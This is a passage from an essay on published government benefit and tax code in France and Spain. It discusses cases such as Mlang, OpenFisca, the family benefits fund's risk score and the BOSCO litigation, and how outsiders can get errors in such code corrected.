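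France has released more benefit and tax code than most countries, but few people seem to have read it closely. The fullest record of such a reading comes from Merigoux and colleagues, who tested the income tax rules and found bugs only in their own program, Mlang.

The project was still useful because the tax authority's calculation passed a demanding outside check and the authority gained a modern compiler. But it led to no known correction of anyone's tax bill, so it does not prove that published code gets errors corrected. The authority's own yearly tests may have already caught most of the mistakes.

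Inspection has a more mixed record with family benefits. The same researchers found that a rule was missing from OpenFisca's code, and the omission was soon corrected, but nobody has shown that this changed a payment. The clearest official correction, of the two faulty ministerial orders on housing benefit, came from investigators who had no usable official code. They had to work through every provision to write their own version, which made them notice gaps that a reader of finished code might have missed. This gives agencies another reason to commission an independent encoding as well as publish their own program.

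Outsiders have also read the code of the risk score that the family benefits fund uses to choose whose claims to investigate. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained older versions, and its 2023 analysis showed that a low income or unemployment raised a person's score. In October 2024 a coalition of organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the fund from using the score. Critics could see from the code which factors to object to, as Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients could from the inputs of Smart Check. Reading the code did not settle whether the factors were unlawful, and the critics needed a court because they could not remove a factor themselves.

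### Why a reader cannot change the program

Someone who finds an error in published code can correct a copy and, if the licence allows, publish it, but the agency's computers will go on running the original. OpenFisca accepted a correction quickly because its maintainers controlled the code and wanted it to be right, and because no payment depended on the change. An outsider who reports a mistake in a program that decides cases has to persuade people with less reason to welcome the correction.

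Before the report helps a claimant, a lawyer at the agency must agree that the code is wrong. Someone with authority must approve the change, and a programmer must make it without breaking anything else, which Colorado's officials were afraid to attempt. Someone must then look for past decisions that the error affected. A right to read the code does not oblige the agency to take any of these steps.

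In the BOSCO case, for example, the Tribunal Supremo ordered the government to give Civio the code so that Civio could compare it with the law. The court did not decide whether BOSCO had wrongly refused widows, and it did not order corrections to the program or a review of old refusals. The National Court had said that the lawfulness of the checking procedure was outside the dispute. If Civio eventually receives the code and finds another error, it will have to start again with a complaint, a news story or another lawsuit. Its first report of errors did not stop the wrongful refusals.

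EU data protection law lets people contest automated decisions about themselves. This may help the person who complains, but an agency can reverse that one refusal by hand without changing the rule. The next person in the same situation will be refused too, and may not know that anyone else has won.

Outsiders should not have the power to edit official code, because anyone who could change an eligibility rule could award themselves a benefit or take one away from others, and an elected government should control its own rules. On public code-sharing sites, people propose changes and the owners decide whether to accept them. An agency could work the same way, as long as it had a duty to answer. A charity might submit a test case about a widow, citing the provision that entitles her to the discount, and the agency would have to correct the code or publish its reasons for disagreeing. The charity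 could challenge those reasons in a court, which would then have a specific legal question to decide instead of a general complaint about a computer.

Some errors are too harmful to leave in place while they are disputed. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, may already be able to act on them. Quintana Carretero points out that it can examine AI systems used by public administrations on its own initiative and issue binding reports on whether they may stay in use. It can also advise courts, which would spare claimants the cost of an expert. If AESIA used these powers, a foundation that found an error could report it to a body able to stop the program.

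It is less certain that they cover BOSCO. One Spanish legal scholar, Ponce Solé, regards the program as an AI system, but it applies rules that people wrote, and the EU's AI Act excludes such software. It would be odd if a regulator could suspend a learned model that refused widows but not a hand-written program that did the same. A legislature that wants errors corrected should define the regulator's power by the decision, such as the refusal of a benefit, rather than by the kind of software that makes it.
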